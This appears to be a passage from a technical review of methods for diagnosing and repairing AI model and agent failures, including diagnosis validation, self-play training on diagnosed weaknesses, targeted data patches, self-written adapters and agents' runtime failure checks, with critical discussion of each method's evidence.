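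DoVer tests each diagnosis by restarting the failed run at the suspected step, changing the plan or instruction there, and running the rest three times. The diagnosis counts as validated if at least two of the three runs succeed, and as refuted if the agents follow the new instruction but get no closer to the answer. On the easiest set of web research questions, 22 of 63 diagnoses were validated, 15 were refuted, 8 were partly validated and 18 were inconclusive. On two harder sets, about 60% were inconclusive.

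One refuted diagnosis was that a web-browsing agent had failed to find a data file. The agent had already opened the file, and an instruction to open it didn't help. In an inconclusive case, the new instruction was to jump to the bottom of a web page, which the agent had no tool for. After Ma and colleagues added a scrolling tool and better handling of PDFs, DoVer could solve three cases that had been inconclusive. They also found failures that any one of several changes could fix, so a diagnosis doesn't have to identify the only possible cause, as long as it leads to a change that works.

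A change that fixes one run may be weak evidence about other tasks. ProbeAgent therefore builds "sibling" tasks, which keep the suspected trigger but change the subject, data or file format. If an agent forgot to save a report after analysing a spreadsheet, a sibling might ask it to query a database and save the result. Huang and colleagues tested 119 explanations this way, 94 of them on at least three siblings. Among those 94 explanations, 48 described an error that never recurred in the siblings, and only 20 described one that recurred in at least two-thirds of them.

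The other explanations may still be right, since an error can have a cause specific to one task, but changing the whole system to fix such an error would gain little. Recurrence also doesn't prove that the trigger causes the failure, because every sibling task contains it. Proving that would also require the agent to succeed on similar tasks without the trigger.

### How EvalRx tests a diagnosis

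The system in *EvalRx*, whose chart-reading repair was an earlier example, applies similar standards to groups of failures. It starts with a model and a set of problems with reference answers, and reserves some of the problems for a final test. The rest of the work has five stages.

In the first stage, the system probes individual cases, including those the model got right. It might check whether the model changes its answer when the question is reworded, or whether the answer breaks the required format. With access to the weights, it can also measure how uncertain the model is about each token, or how much each part of an image influences the answer. If none of the built-in measurements fits a suspected cause, a coding agent can write a new one.

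The second stage looks for measurements associated with failure. Some will appear associated by chance, and testing more measurements makes this more likely. At the usual 5% threshold, testing 26 independent measurements unrelated to failure has a 74% chance of producing at least one false finding.

One correction that the system uses, the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure, works with p-values. A p-value is the probability of a result at least as strong as the observed one if there were no real association. The procedure ranks the $m$ p-values from smallest to largest and finds the largest rank $k$ for which

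$$p_{(k)} \le \frac{k}{m}\alpha.$$

It keeps the first $k$ findings, and under standard assumptions the expected share of false ones among them is at most $\alpha$. With nine measurements and $\alpha$ at 5%, if it keeps only one finding, that finding's p-value must be about 0.0056 or less.

In the third stage, the system writes down one to three hypotheses, which it cannot change later. For each one, it specifies a cause, the cases it should affect, the expected direction of the effect, the statistical test, and the smallest effect that will count. If the hypothesis is that the model underuses short sounds, the system must also specify which questions depend on a short sound, what change to the recording should alter the answers, and in which direction.

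In the fourth stage, the system runs the frozen test. A hypothesis is supported if the effect goes in the predicted direction, is large enough, and remains significant after correction for multiple tests. It is refuted if the evidence contradicts the prediction, and inconclusive otherwise. In the fifth stage, the system looks for a repair, trying prompts first and more invasive changes if prompts fail. It accepts a repair only after comparing the repaired model with the original on the problems set aside at the start.

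These verdicts are weaker than they sound, because the experiments tested each hypothesis on the same cases that had suggested it. Freezing the test prevents changes to it after the result is known, but a chance pattern in those cases will still be there when the test runs on them. The problem is smaller when the test involves a new experiment, such as altering the recordings, than when it re-examines old measurements. *EvalRx* explains that the groups of similar failures were too small to split, and that few hypotheses were supported on held-out cases in pilot runs. The final comparison of models avoids the problem by using fresh cases.

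### Repairs that work for unproved reasons

On ChartQA, the system took 26 measurements of a small model, Gemma-4-E2B. It sent nine to the statistical screen, and one passed, with a p-value of about one in a million, low enough to pass even after correcting for all 26. The system then found support for two hypotheses, one about calculation errors and one about consistency across datasets. These led to the repair described earlier, transcribing the chart before zooming in, which raised accuracy by about 30 points.

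The repair is only loosely related to this diagnosis, because copying out the numbers might prevent calculation errors but would also help a model that simply misreads charts. In another trace, on sorting words alphabetically, the repair matched the diagnosis more closely. Tests supported the hypothesis that a small Nemotron model tends to get stuck repeating itself, and a prompt telling the model to copy the words strictly raised accuracy from 12.0% to 25.6%.

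In the audio trace, the same Gemma model answered questions about recordings from the MMAU benchmark, and the system found no supported diagnosis. Two of its three hypotheses were inconclusive, and the evidence refuted the third, which concerned the model's reliance on what the wording alone makes likely. The system still drew on the inconclusive hypotheses for a repair that made the model verify its answer before committing to it. Accuracy on held-out cases rose from 43.0% to 60.2%.

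A repair can work even when its explanation is unproved. Verifying an answer can catch errors with many different causes, so an improvement from verification is weak evidence for any particular cause. *EvalRx* sensibly reports the gain without claiming to have found the cause. The same caution should apply to the ChartQA repair, because a hypothesis about the failures may be true without explaining why the repair helped.

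A more demanding test is whether the repair helps most on the cases the diagnosis is meant to explain. In the arithmetic example, asking the model to list every condition should mainly fix its answers to problems where a condition appears late. If it fixed just as many addition errors, the model may just benefit from writing more. The difference may not matter to an engineer who only wants a higher score, but it matters once someone uses the diagnosis to choose the next repair or applies the same repair to another model.

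### What diagnosis adds

*EvalRx* reports gains of 1.4 to 10.9 percentage points, with an average of 5.8, across all 12 combinations of four model families and three modalities (text, images and audio). On individual tasks, performance improved in 30 of 36 settings. Larger models also gained. Average gains across six tasks were 7.9, 16.5 and 14.1 points for Gemma models with roughly 2, 4 and 12 billion weights, respectively.

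Each setting had at most one accepted repair, so these results don't show whether gains accumulate over several rounds. They are also weak evidence that models can diagnose themselves. Claude Code, running the model Opus 5, did the diagnosing in the main experiments, while the models under repair were much weaker, many with only 2 to 4 billion weights. When an agent based on Gemini 3.1 Pro took over for the text tasks, 12 of 16 settings improved, by 5.1 points on average. (The traces above also come from that agent, because Claude Code's output was hard to read.)

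The biggest gap is that nobody compared this method with a direct search for repairs using the same resources, which *EvalRx* leaves to future work. Even without statistical screening, an agent as capable as Claude Code might think of transcribing a chart. Other studies partly address this question.

Wang, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Diagnosis Before Recovery*, used a diagnosis to narrow a fixed list of possible repairs. In the household tasks of ALFWorld, for example, the main problem was invalid actions, so the system considered only repairs that guard against them. Searching the full list without a diagnosis reached the same accuracy but involved many more combinations.

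*AgentTether* (2026) compared retries guided by a diagnosis with blind retries on 123 tasks that an agent had failed. Guided retries repaired 60% of the tasks, compared with 43% for blind retries, and used about 16% fewer tokens. The guidance drew on a detector trained on normal runs, so it included information from outside the failed attempt.

A wrong diagnosis may do harm. *DistDebug-Bench* (2026) gave a repair agent diagnoses of bugs in distributed systems, which are programs that run across several machines. On ten bugs with good diagnoses, the agent edited the right block of code in 60.0% of attempts, compared with 56.7% without a diagnosis, and its cost fell from $1.44 to $1.02. On ten bugs with poor diagnoses, the share fell from 6.7% without a diagnosis to zero with one, though that drop could be as little as two attempts in 30. A comparison on six bugs that had diagnoses of both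 kinds is more convincing. The share was 50 percentage points higher with the good diagnosis than with the bad one.

Diagnosis seems most useful when there are many possible repairs and each takes a lot of resources to try. If there are only a few and they are easy to try, testing them all may work just as well. In the earlier training-data experiment by Peng and colleagues, repairs chosen by diagnosis did no better than random changes, so a repair loop should include some random changes for comparison.

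### Whether models notice their own failures

All of these methods start from a failure already found. Once a system is in use, there may be no reference answers, and repair begins only if something signals a failure. *Blind to What They Can Fix* (Cao, Deng and Kersting, 2026) examines whether AI agents prepare for this.

The agents wrote programs that perform a task without calling a language model at each step, and improved them over repeated runs. Some of the program formats also required runtime checks, code that tests at every step whether the program's assumptions still hold. Cao and colleagues then froze the programs and changed the environment in ways that left the task possible. Separate sessions that had never seen the programs wrote most of the changes. A program counted as failing if it kept less than half of its original score, and its checks counted as missing the failure if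 they raised an alarm in fewer than five of ten runs.

The main results are for Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. The table compares its checks with two simple alternatives. The outcome rule raises an alarm when the program's successes fall below half their usual number. The general monitor learns the normal range of many recorded statistics from 20 ordinary runs and raises an alarm when they leave that range.

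| Task | Failures | Missed by the program's own checks | Missed by the outcome rule | Missed by the general monitor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Seaquest, an arcade game | 168 | 52% | 7% | 5% |
| Kangaroo, an arcade game | 22 | 55% | 9% | 18% |
| Adding and removing servers | 25 | 64% | 8% | 0% |
| AppWorld, compiling a daily report from apps | 28 | 89% | not available | 61% |
| Craftax, a survival game | 8 | 0% | 25% | 0% |

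Codex could usually repair failures that had raised no alarm, whether its checks had missed them or the program had no checks. When the researchers called it back without saying what had changed, it repaired 69 of 77 such failures in Seaquest and all 92 in the server and AppWorld tasks. When given records to examine, it also identified a changed environment in all 120 Seaquest episodes from failing programs and in none of the 80 episodes where the environment had not changed.

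The checks mostly failed because they tested the wrong things. In the game Seaquest, a submarine rescues divers, and one program checked that reaching a diver added one to the number on board. After a change made the divers swim away, the submarine never reached one, so the check had nothing to test and reported no problem while rescues fell to zero.

Cao and colleagues then added a paragraph to the instructions, explaining that only a broken check would call the agent back. All 16 new Seaquest programs checked that rescues kept happening. The share of missed failures was 6%, compared with 69% for new programs written without the paragraph. In AppWorld, the share fell from 95% to zero. But three open-weight models given the same explanation still missed 84% to 100% of AppWorld failures.

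Broader coverage can cause more false alarms. When the researchers told Codex to record every kind of object and the range of every number, the resulting monitors caught every failure but raised alarms in 99.8% of normal episodes. The general monitor in the table has a milder form of this problem. It rarely raised alarms in normal runs outside AppWorld and Craftax, but in the first three tasks it raised an alarm for 52% to 69% of the changes that did no serious harm.

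In simulated ten-day deployments of failing Seaquest programs, better detection helped far more than better repair. The programs achieved 35% of their normal value when nobody called the agent, 46% when their own checks called it, and 81% when the general monitor did. Replacing the agent with a perfect repairer, but keeping the programs' own checks, added only one point to the 46%.

The exact miss rates are uncertain because the failures are concentrated. Five changes caused 187 of the 295 Seaquest failures, a total that includes programs without checks. Given the small number of programs and changes, one can be confident that the checks miss more than half of the failures only in AppWorld. The researchers chose AppWorld's definition of failure after two earlier definitions had produced too few failures, although 16 new programs later gave a similar result. The standard instructions for the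 other tasks also left out the fact that the programs would run unattended. This may explain part of the gap, but AppWorld's instructions included that fact and its checks were still the worst.

Agents that watch every step can miss failures too. *Loud Failures, Quiet Failures* (Kraishan, 2026) inserted faults into the tools of agents running on six models. The agents treated the result as a problem in 91.3% of trials when the tool returned an explicit error, but in only 58.8% when it returned a plausible wrong value. They also reported problems in 26.8% of trials where the tool worked properly, so some of the apparent detections were probably false alarms.

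Kraishan also told two of the models to check briefly whether each result was what they expected, but this made no measurable difference. Codex improved after an explanation of what its checks were for. Such an explanation may be more useful than a general request to be careful, though the models and tasks also differed.

A model may carry information about an error without showing it in its answer. *The Knowing-Saying Gap* (2026) used chains of arithmetic in which an earlier result had been silently corrupted. A probe (a simple classifier that reads a model's internal activity) could detect the corruption, but the model's words and later behaviour did not reflect it. If this is common, internal measurements could reveal failures that self-critique misses.

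### Where a repair breaks down

A repair can also fail after the problem is found, and the final score doesn't show why. *Learning the Loop, Not Just the Page* (Meng, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) studies a model that writes interactive web pages, criticises them and rewrites them. When criticising a page, the model sees the requirements and the code but not the results of browser tests. It gives a verdict on each requirement and recommends a change if it finds a fault. Comparing the verdict, the recommendation and the new code with the test results shows which step went wrong.

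Sometimes the critique was wrong. On a page for sharing chat messages, the critic flagged message selection as broken because a hidden checkbox didn't update. Other code controlled the visible selection and already worked. The rewrite updated the checkbox, which was harmless but unnecessary.

In other cases, the critic's verdict was right but its recommendation was too vague or aimed at the wrong code. One search page was supposed to show the number of results in each tab. The critic correctly marked this requirement as unmet but recommended changing how the page matched result types. The model made that change, but the numbers were still missing. On another page, the critic spotted a missing piece of code but overlooked a second error, so following its advice did not fix the page.

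Finally, the model sometimes carried out good advice badly. In two critiques of an audit page, the advice was to connect a control to the code that should respond to it. One rewrite did so and passed the test, while another left the connection out. On a page of trending topics, the advice to show when the user had liked a post was correct, but the rewrite confused the user's own like with the total number of likes. The count, which had worked before, stopped updating correctly.

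Meng and colleagues measure the critic in two ways. Its discriminability is

$$D = a_{\text{fail}} + a_{\text{pass}} - 1,$$

where $a_{\text{fail}}$ is the share of unmet requirements that it marks as unmet, and $a_{\text{pass}}$ is the share of satisfied requirements that it marks as satisfied. A critic that calls everything broken scores 1 on the first and 0 on the second, so $D$ is zero. Its helpfulness is the average test score of the rewrites that follow its advice, minus the score of the original page.

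Neither discriminability nor helpfulness is enough alone. Two critiques of a petition page gave the same verdicts and had the same discriminability, 0.75, but only one found the fault that stopped people from signing. Helpfulness would distinguish the two critiques, but it also depends on how well the model carries out the advice.

Training results also support using both measures. Meng and colleagues trained Qwen3.5-9B in all three roles, varying only how they rewarded the critic, and tested the rewritten pages on two benchmarks.

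| What the critic's training rewarded | WebRise | WebGen-Bench |
|---|---|---|
| No critic, only a second draft | 40.0 | 26.7 |
| Discriminability | 40.5 | 33.2 |
| Helpfulness | 38.0 | 34.6 |
| Both from the start | 39.5 | 33.2 |
| Discriminability first, then both | 41.5 | 38.9 |

A critic clearly helped on WebGen-Bench, where the best version scored 12.2 points higher than a second draft written without one. On WebRise it scored only 1.5 points higher, and two of the critics led to lower scores than using no critic.

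The cases are hand-picked, so they don't show how often each kind of breakdown occurs. An engineer could estimate those rates by generating several critiques of the same page and several rewrites from each critique, as Meng and colleagues did during training. If every rewrite from one critique fails while those from another succeed, the first critique or its recommendation is probably at fault. If only some rewrites from a critique fail, the critique was good enough to produce a success, so it makes more sense to retry the rewrite than to look for a new diagnosis.

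## Repairing the model by further training

Before a model can train on a diagnosis such as "misses conditions stated late", the loop must turn it into worked examples for fine-tuning, or into problems and a way to grade the answers for reinforcement learning. An engineer might ask a language model to write 500 new word problems with a condition near the end. Getting correct answers to these problems is usually the hard part, because the model under repair often gets them wrong and nobody has written reference answers.

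Suppose the engineer manages this, trains the model, and sees its accuracy on fresh problems rise from 60% to 68%. The diagnosis may still have contributed nothing, because practice on 500 ordinary word problems might have helped just as much as practice on the 500 targeted ones. The most useful measure of this kind of repair is therefore how much more targeted practice improves accuracy than the same amount of untargeted practice.

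### How DiagEvo turns mistakes into questions

*Learning What to Practice* (Wei, Ding and colleagues, 2026) describes DiagEvo, a self-play system that trains models on mathematics questions without reference answers. One model, the challenger, writes questions, and another, the solver, learns to answer them. R-Zero, an earlier self-play system, rewards the challenger for questions that are moderately hard for the solver and that don't repeat each other. DiagEvo keeps that reward and adds a memory, visible only to the challenger, of what the solver gets wrong.

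In each round, the solver answers every new question 12 times, and the most common answer becomes the pseudo-label. If $p_1$ is the share of answers that agree with it, and $p_2$ is the share for the second most common answer, the system keeps the question only if

$$0.25 \le p_1 \le 0.75 \quad \text{and} \quad p_1 \ge 1.6\,p_2.$$

With 12 answers, the first condition requires the winning answer to have between three and nine votes, which removes questions that are very easy or that produce no agreement. The second removes questions where the vote is close. A lead of six votes to three is enough, but five to four is not, because another 12 answers could easily have produced a different pseudo-label. The solver then makes eight new attempts at each remaining question, and GRPO rewards the attempts that agree with the pseudo-label. Neither condition can detect a mistake that most of the answers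 share, and these mistakes can build up from round to round.

The system draws its diagnoses from failed attempts, meaning those that disagree with the pseudo-label. For each question, it has saved one solution that reached the majority answer. A separate language model, the diagnostician, compares this solution with a failed attempt to find the first step where their reasoning differs. It describes the cause in 10 to 20 words, leaving out the question's numbers, or reports that the difference was a trivial slip. Its instructions include a warning that the majority answer may be wrong, so the diagnosis explains a disagreement, and the "failed" attempt will sometimes be the correct one.

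One question was to solve $\log_2(x-1) + \log_2(x-5) = 3$. Both attempts arrived at $3 \pm 2\sqrt{3}$, but the logarithms exist only when $x$ is greater than 5, which rules out the smaller value. Only one attempt included this check. The diagnostician recorded that the solver fails to check candidate solutions against the original restrictions after rearranging an equation. Because this description isn't specific to logarithms, the challenger can write questions that test for the same failure in other areas of mathematics.

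The memory groups related causes under broader skills and counts the failures for each cause. A new cause starts as Active, meaning the challenger may target it. It becomes Mastered, and its count resets to zero, once the winning answers to questions about it average at least 70% of the votes. A single new failure makes it Active again. The label "Mastered" slightly overstates the result, since the vote share shows only that the solver answers such questions consistently.

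The failure counts also determine how many of the next round's questions are targeted. Let $F$ be the total number of failures counted against Active causes, $F_1$ the number in the first round, and $z = F/F_1$. The share of free questions, which the challenger writes without using the memory, is

$$\varepsilon = \frac{1}{1 + z/k},$$

where the constant $k$ sets the balance. If $k$ is 1 and the count has fallen to half its first-round level, then $z$ is 0.5 and the share is $1/1.5$, or 0.67. Two-thirds of the questions are then free and one-third are targeted. Wei and colleagues set $k$ to 0.5, which favours targeted questions. With that setting, the same count gives an even split, and straight after the first round, when $z$ is 1, only a third of the questions are free.

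Among the Active causes, one with 30 failures gets three times as many questions as one with 10. As causes become Mastered, their failures drop out of the total and the challenger returns to free questions. These can reveal weaknesses not yet in the memory.

Where possible, a targeted question combines an Active cause with a Mastered one from the same skill. In the example, the challenger combined the missing check with an older weakness, which was using an inequality to find a lower bound without checking whether any input reaches it. The new question was to find the greatest lower bound of an expression and the number of inputs that attain it. The bound is 2 and no input attains it, so a solver that skips the check will probably get the second part wrong. On questions about the missing check, the winning answer's average share of votes rose over three rounds from 48.2% to 65.6% and then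 75.0%, which made the cause Mastered.

### How much the diagnoses contribute

The main experiments used the base version of Qwen3-8B, which has not been trained to follow instructions. Wei and colleagues measured its accuracy on five mathematics benchmarks and four general ones.

| Training of Qwen3-8B | Mathematics | General | All nine |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 63.4% | 33.2% | 50.0% |
| R-Zero | 67.8% | 36.2% | 53.8% |
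| DiagEvo with free questions only | 69.5% | 37.2% | 55.1% |
| DiagEvo | 72.3% | 38.8% | 57.4% |

The best competing system, DARC, scored 56.3% and used outside documents. DiagEvo trained only on mathematics, so its gains in other subjects came from transfer.

The version in the third row tests the diagnoses. It kept the filter and the training of the challenger but never used the memory, and like the full system it had seven rounds to reach its best score. It gained 5.1 points, compared with 7.4 for the full system. The memory accounts for the other 2.3 points, a little under a third of the improvement. Across three runs of the full system, scores on single benchmarks had standard deviations of 0.2 to 1.3 points, so an average difference of 2.3 points over nine benchmarks is probably real.

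Two other models also improved. The smaller Qwen3-4B went from 41.8% to 53.5%, compared with 47.9% for R-Zero, and OctoThinker-8B went from 24.7% to 41.9%, compared with 34.9%. Some of OctoThinker's gain is less impressive than it looks, because before training it scored 15.7% on GPQA-Diamond, a science test with four options per question, where guessing would score 25%. It must often have failed to give a usable answer, and almost any training with a required answer format would help with that. Wei and colleagues did not report a version without the memory for these two models, so only the Qwen3-8B results show how much the diagnoses contributed.

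Removing parts of the memory system shows which of them matter.

| Version of DiagEvo | Mathematics | General |
|---|---|---|
| Full system | 72.3% | 38.8% |
| Each Active cause paired with any Mastered one | 71.3% | 37.9% |
| Causes never paired | 70.8% | 37.5% |
| Causes never become Mastered | 70.1% | 37.1% |
| Targeted questions only | 70.1% | 37.6% |
| Free questions only | 69.5% | 37.2% |

Diagnosing the causes of failures helped little by itself. When causes never became Mastered, the system still diagnosed failures and targeted them, but it scored only 0.6 points higher in mathematics than with free questions alone, and no higher on the general tests. This was partly because the counts never reset, so targeted questions crowded out the free ones. Most of the gains came from stopping practice on a weakness at the right time and from combining weaknesses in one question. Adjusting the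 mix of questions during training also helped, since the best fixed mix, with 30% free questions, scored 71.2% in mathematics.

Without the memory, the challenger's questions grew from an average of 46 words to 169, mostly through added story text, but with it they stayed near 73. The memory may have helped because any list of specific mathematical weaknesses would give the challenger better ideas, whether or not this solver had those weaknesses. Giving the challenger a list diagnosed from a different model would test this. If the solver improved just as much, the benefit would come from varied prompts, and the solver's own evaluation report would have contributed very little.

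Replacing the default diagnostician, which has 4 billion weights, with one of 235 billion raised the nine-benchmark average only slightly, from 57.4% to 58.2%. The largest gain was on olympiad problems, from 51.4% to 53.8%. Having a successful attempt for comparison may make the diagnostician's task easy, because it has to find a difference between two solutions rather than solve the problem itself. Diagnosis and memory upkeep took 5.7% of the training time.

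The method still relies on outside help in two ways. The diagnostician is a fully trained, instruction-following model rather than the solver, and Wei and colleagues used 600 questions with known answers to tune the settings and pick the best saved version from each run.

### Patching the training data

DiagEvo's challenger generates questions from its existing knowledge. These questions can exercise a skill, such as checking a solution, but they are a poor way to teach facts the model has never learned, because that requires a source that contains those facts.

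Pan, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Programming with Data*, start from about 117,000 textbook-level documents in 16 subjects, from physics to sociology. A language model picks out the best passages and extracts three layers from them. The first layer contains 43,953 reasoning chains of about nine steps each. The second splits every chain into relations, which are statements that link one step to the next. The third contains the 227,869 concepts that appear in those relations. In a passage on electrolysis, for example, the chain runs from a compound breaking up into ions to metal collecting on an electrode. One relation links the movement of the ions to the order in which they discharge, and one concept is the electrochemical series, the ranking that determines that order.

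The chains become a multiple-choice test, while the relations and concepts become 160,000 training examples. Each test question requires several links but each training example covers only one, so a model shouldn't be able to pass by memorising its training data. Working from the chains downwards also guarantees that every concept belongs to at least one chain, and so could appear in a test question.

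After a first round of fine-tuning, a language model reads each failed test question with the right answer and the tested model's answer. It classifies the failure as a concept gap if the tested model lacks or confuses a piece of knowledge, or as a reasoning deficit if that model has the pieces but doesn't combine them properly. Qwen2.5-7B failed 4,804 of 14,072 questions, and the diagnoses included 1,509 concept gaps and 3,093 reasoning deficits.

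One medical question was why cells stop responding when blood potassium is too high. The model recognised the signs on a heart trace but missed the mechanism, in which sodium channels shut down and cannot reset. The system classified this as a concept gap and traced it to the concept "sodium inactivation" and the relation that explains why the channels stay shut.

Each class has its own kind of patch, a small batch of new training examples. For a concept gap, the examples define the concept and contrast it with similar ones. For a reasoning deficit, they work through the failed chain step by step. The system writes 20 examples for every failure, which would be about 96,000 for Qwen2.5-7B.

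Training only on patches could make the model forget what it already knew, so the system fills the rest of the new training set with old examples. This is called replay. It chooses old examples about relations that the patches don't cover, so that the model reviews its earlier knowledge while the patches deal with the failures. The new set has 160,000 examples, the same number as the old one. According to the paper's methods section, training then restarts from the original base model. (Its results section instead describes training the already fine-tuned model further, which would give the repaired model about twice as much practice.)

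All nine models improved on the test, and the weakest improved most.

| Model | After first training | After patches | Gain in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 30.4% | 63.0% | 32.7 |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 50.4% | 67.9% | 17.5 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 65.9% | 70.8% | 4.9 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 70.1% | 76.3% | 6.2 |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 76.5% | 78.8% | 2.3 |
| Qwen3-4B | 65.8% | 67.5% | 1.7 |
| Qwen3-8B | 72.3% | 76.0% | 3.7 |
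| Qwen3-14B | 76.4% | 77.2% | 0.8 |
| Qwen3-32B | 77.4% | 79.5% | 2.2 |

Llama's 32.7-point gain is the least informative. Pan and colleagues attribute the model's first score to an inability to follow the test's format, so much of the gain may have come from learning that format.

Targeting also caused some regressions. The system allocates training examples to subjects in proportion to the number of questions the model fails in each, but the test has only 200 astronomy questions, compared with 1,000 in most other subjects. Qwen2.5-7B failed 75 astronomy questions, which is 1.6% of its failures. Astronomy would therefore drop from 10,000 training examples to about 2,500, even though the model's failure rate was higher there than in the average subject. That model still gained a point in astronomy, but all four Qwen3 models lost between one and seven points. Allocating examples by each subject's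 failure rate would avoid this problem.

On tests from outside the system, the patched models mostly matched their original versions. Eight of the nine scored at least as well on parts of MMLU as they had before any fine-tuning, with a median change of about 0.3 points. The eight Qwen models also scored about the same as before on parts of C-Eval, a set of Chinese exams, but Llama's score fell from 60.6% to 50.2%. The first round of training had lowered it to 49.5%, and the patches and replay recovered less than a point. Pan and colleagues didn't train a version without replay, so it isn't clear how much forgetting the replay prevented.

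### When the test and the patches share a source

The failures that guide the patches come from the same test that then measures the repair. *Programming with Data* compares this to fixing software, where a programmer finds a failing test, corrects the code and runs the test again. Rerunning the test is a sensible way to confirm a particular fix, but the questions are no longer held out, so the scores are weak evidence of general improvement.

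In the first round, the system kept reasoning chains out of the training data, but the patches remove much of that separation. The instructions for patching a reasoning deficit call for teaching the exact chain that the model couldn't construct for the failed question. The instructions for concept gaps go further by including examples of the model's error and calling for at least two questions that correct it. The suggested form is to ask why the wrong answer is wrong and the correct answer is correct. The repaired model can therefore see the substance of a test answer even if it never sees the test question word for word.

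The gains therefore show that fine-tuning can teach a model material it has just failed on, but not that the model improves on new problems. The best available evidence on new problems is the median change of 0.3 points on MMLU. A fairer test would split the chains into two halves, write patches only for failures in one half, and measure the repaired model on the other. This limitation may matter less to someone who only needs a model to learn one manual, since the test covers the material the model should know.

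A change in question format may also explain the gains. Most test questions have more than one correct option, and the model scores nothing unless it selects exactly the right set. Of Qwen2.5-7B's 4,804 failures, 4,787 were on questions of this kind. In both examples the paper reproduces from its diagnostic report, the model had chosen every correct option plus one wrong one. Questions with several correct options made up 6.8% of the first training set but 30% of the patches. A model could gain several points just by learning to be more selective, whatever subject the extra questions were about.

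Pan and colleagues compare their patches with data from other methods, using Qwen2.5-7B and equal numbers of examples. With 5,000 examples per subject, the patched model scored 72.1%, while the best alternative scored 56.2%. The gap looks smaller when each method uses the number of examples that worked best for it. Alpaca, a simple method in which a language model makes up the training examples, reached 68.1% with 2,000 per subject, higher than the 65.9% from the system's own first training set, which had 10,000 per subject.

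None of these alternatives isolates the effect of the diagnosis, because they also differ from the patches in source, format and style of explanation. Isolating it would require a comparison with patches in the same formats for randomly chosen chains. If those raised the score by almost as much, sorting the failures would have added little.

The paper also doesn't name the model that writes the patches. If that model is much stronger than the one being repaired, it might correct errors and explain ideas using its own knowledge. The repaired model would then be learning partly from the stronger one, and the system might work less well if a model had to write its own patches.

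### Training an adapter on each lesson

In Self-Direction, a method from Kansal and colleagues, the model writes its own training material after each failure. When a grader rejects an agent's work, the model reads the task, a condensed log of what it did, and a short reason such as "wrong answer" or "ran out of steps". It doesn't see the correct answer or any hidden tests. It then writes up to 24 short examples of the procedure that was missing and trains a small adapter on them. The agent tries the task again with the adapter loaded and, if that fails, makes one last attempt without it. Writing the examples and building the adapter take about eight minutes in total.

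One agent had to listen to a recipe for strawberry pie and list the ingredients of the filling. It wrote "lemon juice" where the recording specified freshly squeezed lemon juice, and the grader rejected the list. The model's training examples taught a general procedure for turning a recording into a list: transcribe it, find the relevant part, leave out the quantities, and check the required format. One example asked for the dry ingredients in a different recipe. With the adapter trained on these examples, the agent produced the expected list.

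On GAIA, a set of 165 research tasks that require web search and other tools, success rose from 38.8% to 55.8%. Some of that gain came from trying again. The same agent solved 49.7% of the tasks in at least one of three plain attempts, and seven of the 28 tasks that Self-Direction recovered were solved on the last attempt, with no adapter loaded. Self-Direction averaged 2.1 attempts per task, similar to the 2.1 to 2.2 that plain retries would have averaged if they had stopped at the first success.

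On other tasks, the advantage over plain retries almost disappeared. Self-Direction reached 66.3% on Terminal-Bench, a set of command-line tasks, compared with 65.3% for three plain attempts. On 100 web browser tasks, it solved 54 and the plain attempts solved 55. A benefit this small wouldn't justify the extra training if the only aim were to finish the current task.

The reason to repair a model by training is that the improvement should last. Kansal and colleagues retested the agent on 185 tasks it had failed, presenting each task three times and allowing up to two attempts each time. With the stored adapters, the agent solved 18.9% of the tasks all three times, compared with 9.7% without them. Both versions had the same number of attempts, so extra tries can't explain the difference, and the adapters must have retained something useful, at least about the tasks that produced them.

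The evidence on new tasks is more limited. In one experiment, the agent built 28 adapters from failures on GAIA's easiest level and used them on 86 harder tasks. It solved 35 of these on the first attempt. The adapters recovered nine of the 51 failures, while a second attempt without them recovered two. This is the best sign that the lessons transfer, although the numbers are small. In another experiment, three adapters from one category of office tasks recovered three of six failures in another category, but the paper gives no figure for retrying those six without adapters.

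Kansal and colleagues also ran the agent through all 165 GAIA tasks in random order, reusing adapters from earlier tasks under three settings. The reused adapters fixed 41 of 282 later failures, or 14.5%. Other results on GAIA suggest that one plain retry fixes between 10% and 18% of failures, so reuse may have added little. Some successes do look like genuine transfer. After failing to count a researcher's publications, the agent trained an adapter on reading every page of a long record before counting. The adapter didn't fix the original task, but it later helped the agent count the revisions of a Wikipedia article correctly.

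The content of a lesson makes a difference. When the agent loaded the adapter for the failed task, it recovered 21 of 101 failures on GAIA (20.8%). When it loaded the least similar adapter instead, it recovered only 9.6%. Both adapters were trained in the same way on text the model had written, so training on just any self-written lesson isn't enough. However, the comparison exaggerates the benefit of a matching adapter, because a mismatched one does harm.

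### Learning to write better training data

In Self-Direction, the model gets no feedback on how well it wrote its lessons. If an adapter fails, the agent moves on without using the failure to improve its next lesson. SEAL, which Zweiger, Pari and colleagues (2025) introduced in *Self-Adapting Language Models*, rewards the model for writing training data based on the effect of training on that data.

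In one of its experiments, a model reads a passage and writes notes that restate it and draw out its implications. A copy of the model trains on the notes and then answers questions about the passage without seeing it. Notes that lead to more correct answers earn a higher reward, and the model trains to write more notes like them. With Qwen2.5-7B, training on the passage alone led to correct answers on 33.5% of questions about new passages. Adding notes the model wrote before any reward-based training raised this to 39.7%, and notes written after two rounds of that training raised it to 47.0%. Notes by GPT-4.1, a much stronger model, gave 46.3%.

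The increase from 39.7% to 47.0% came from more useful notes rather than more study of the passages, since in both cases the model trained on a passage and its own notes. In the terms used at the start, this is a modest case of improving the improver, because part of the repair procedure got better and the improvement carried over to passages the model hadn't seen.

But SEAL doesn't diagnose anything. Its reward reflects how many answers were right after training, and the model never examines which were wrong or why. The reward also depends on questions with known answers, and computing it takes a lot of compute because every set of notes needs its own short training run before it can be scored. When the researchers trained one model on a series of passages, its answers about earlier passages became less accurate. SEAL had no replay to prevent this. Self-Direction avoids the problem by keeping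 each lesson in a separate adapter.

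## Repairing without training

Training needs data, hardware and access to the weights, and people who use a model through a company's website usually have none of these. They can still tell the model that its answer was wrong and let it try again. They can also save a lesson in the prompt so that the improvement outlasts the conversation. Someone who has the weights can also change a few of them directly, without a training run.

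### Trying again with feedback

A retry can succeed by luck. If a model solves a problem 10% of the time, eight independent attempts will include at least one success 57% of the time, so feedback helps only if eight attempts with it succeed more often than that. If the model never solves the problem without feedback, more attempts alone won't help, and the feedback has to supply whatever is missing.

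A model that can't solve a problem often can't repair its solution either. A failed test may show that a program returns 7 instead of 9. But if the program uses the wrong algorithm, repairing it means finding the right one, which is the task the model has just failed.

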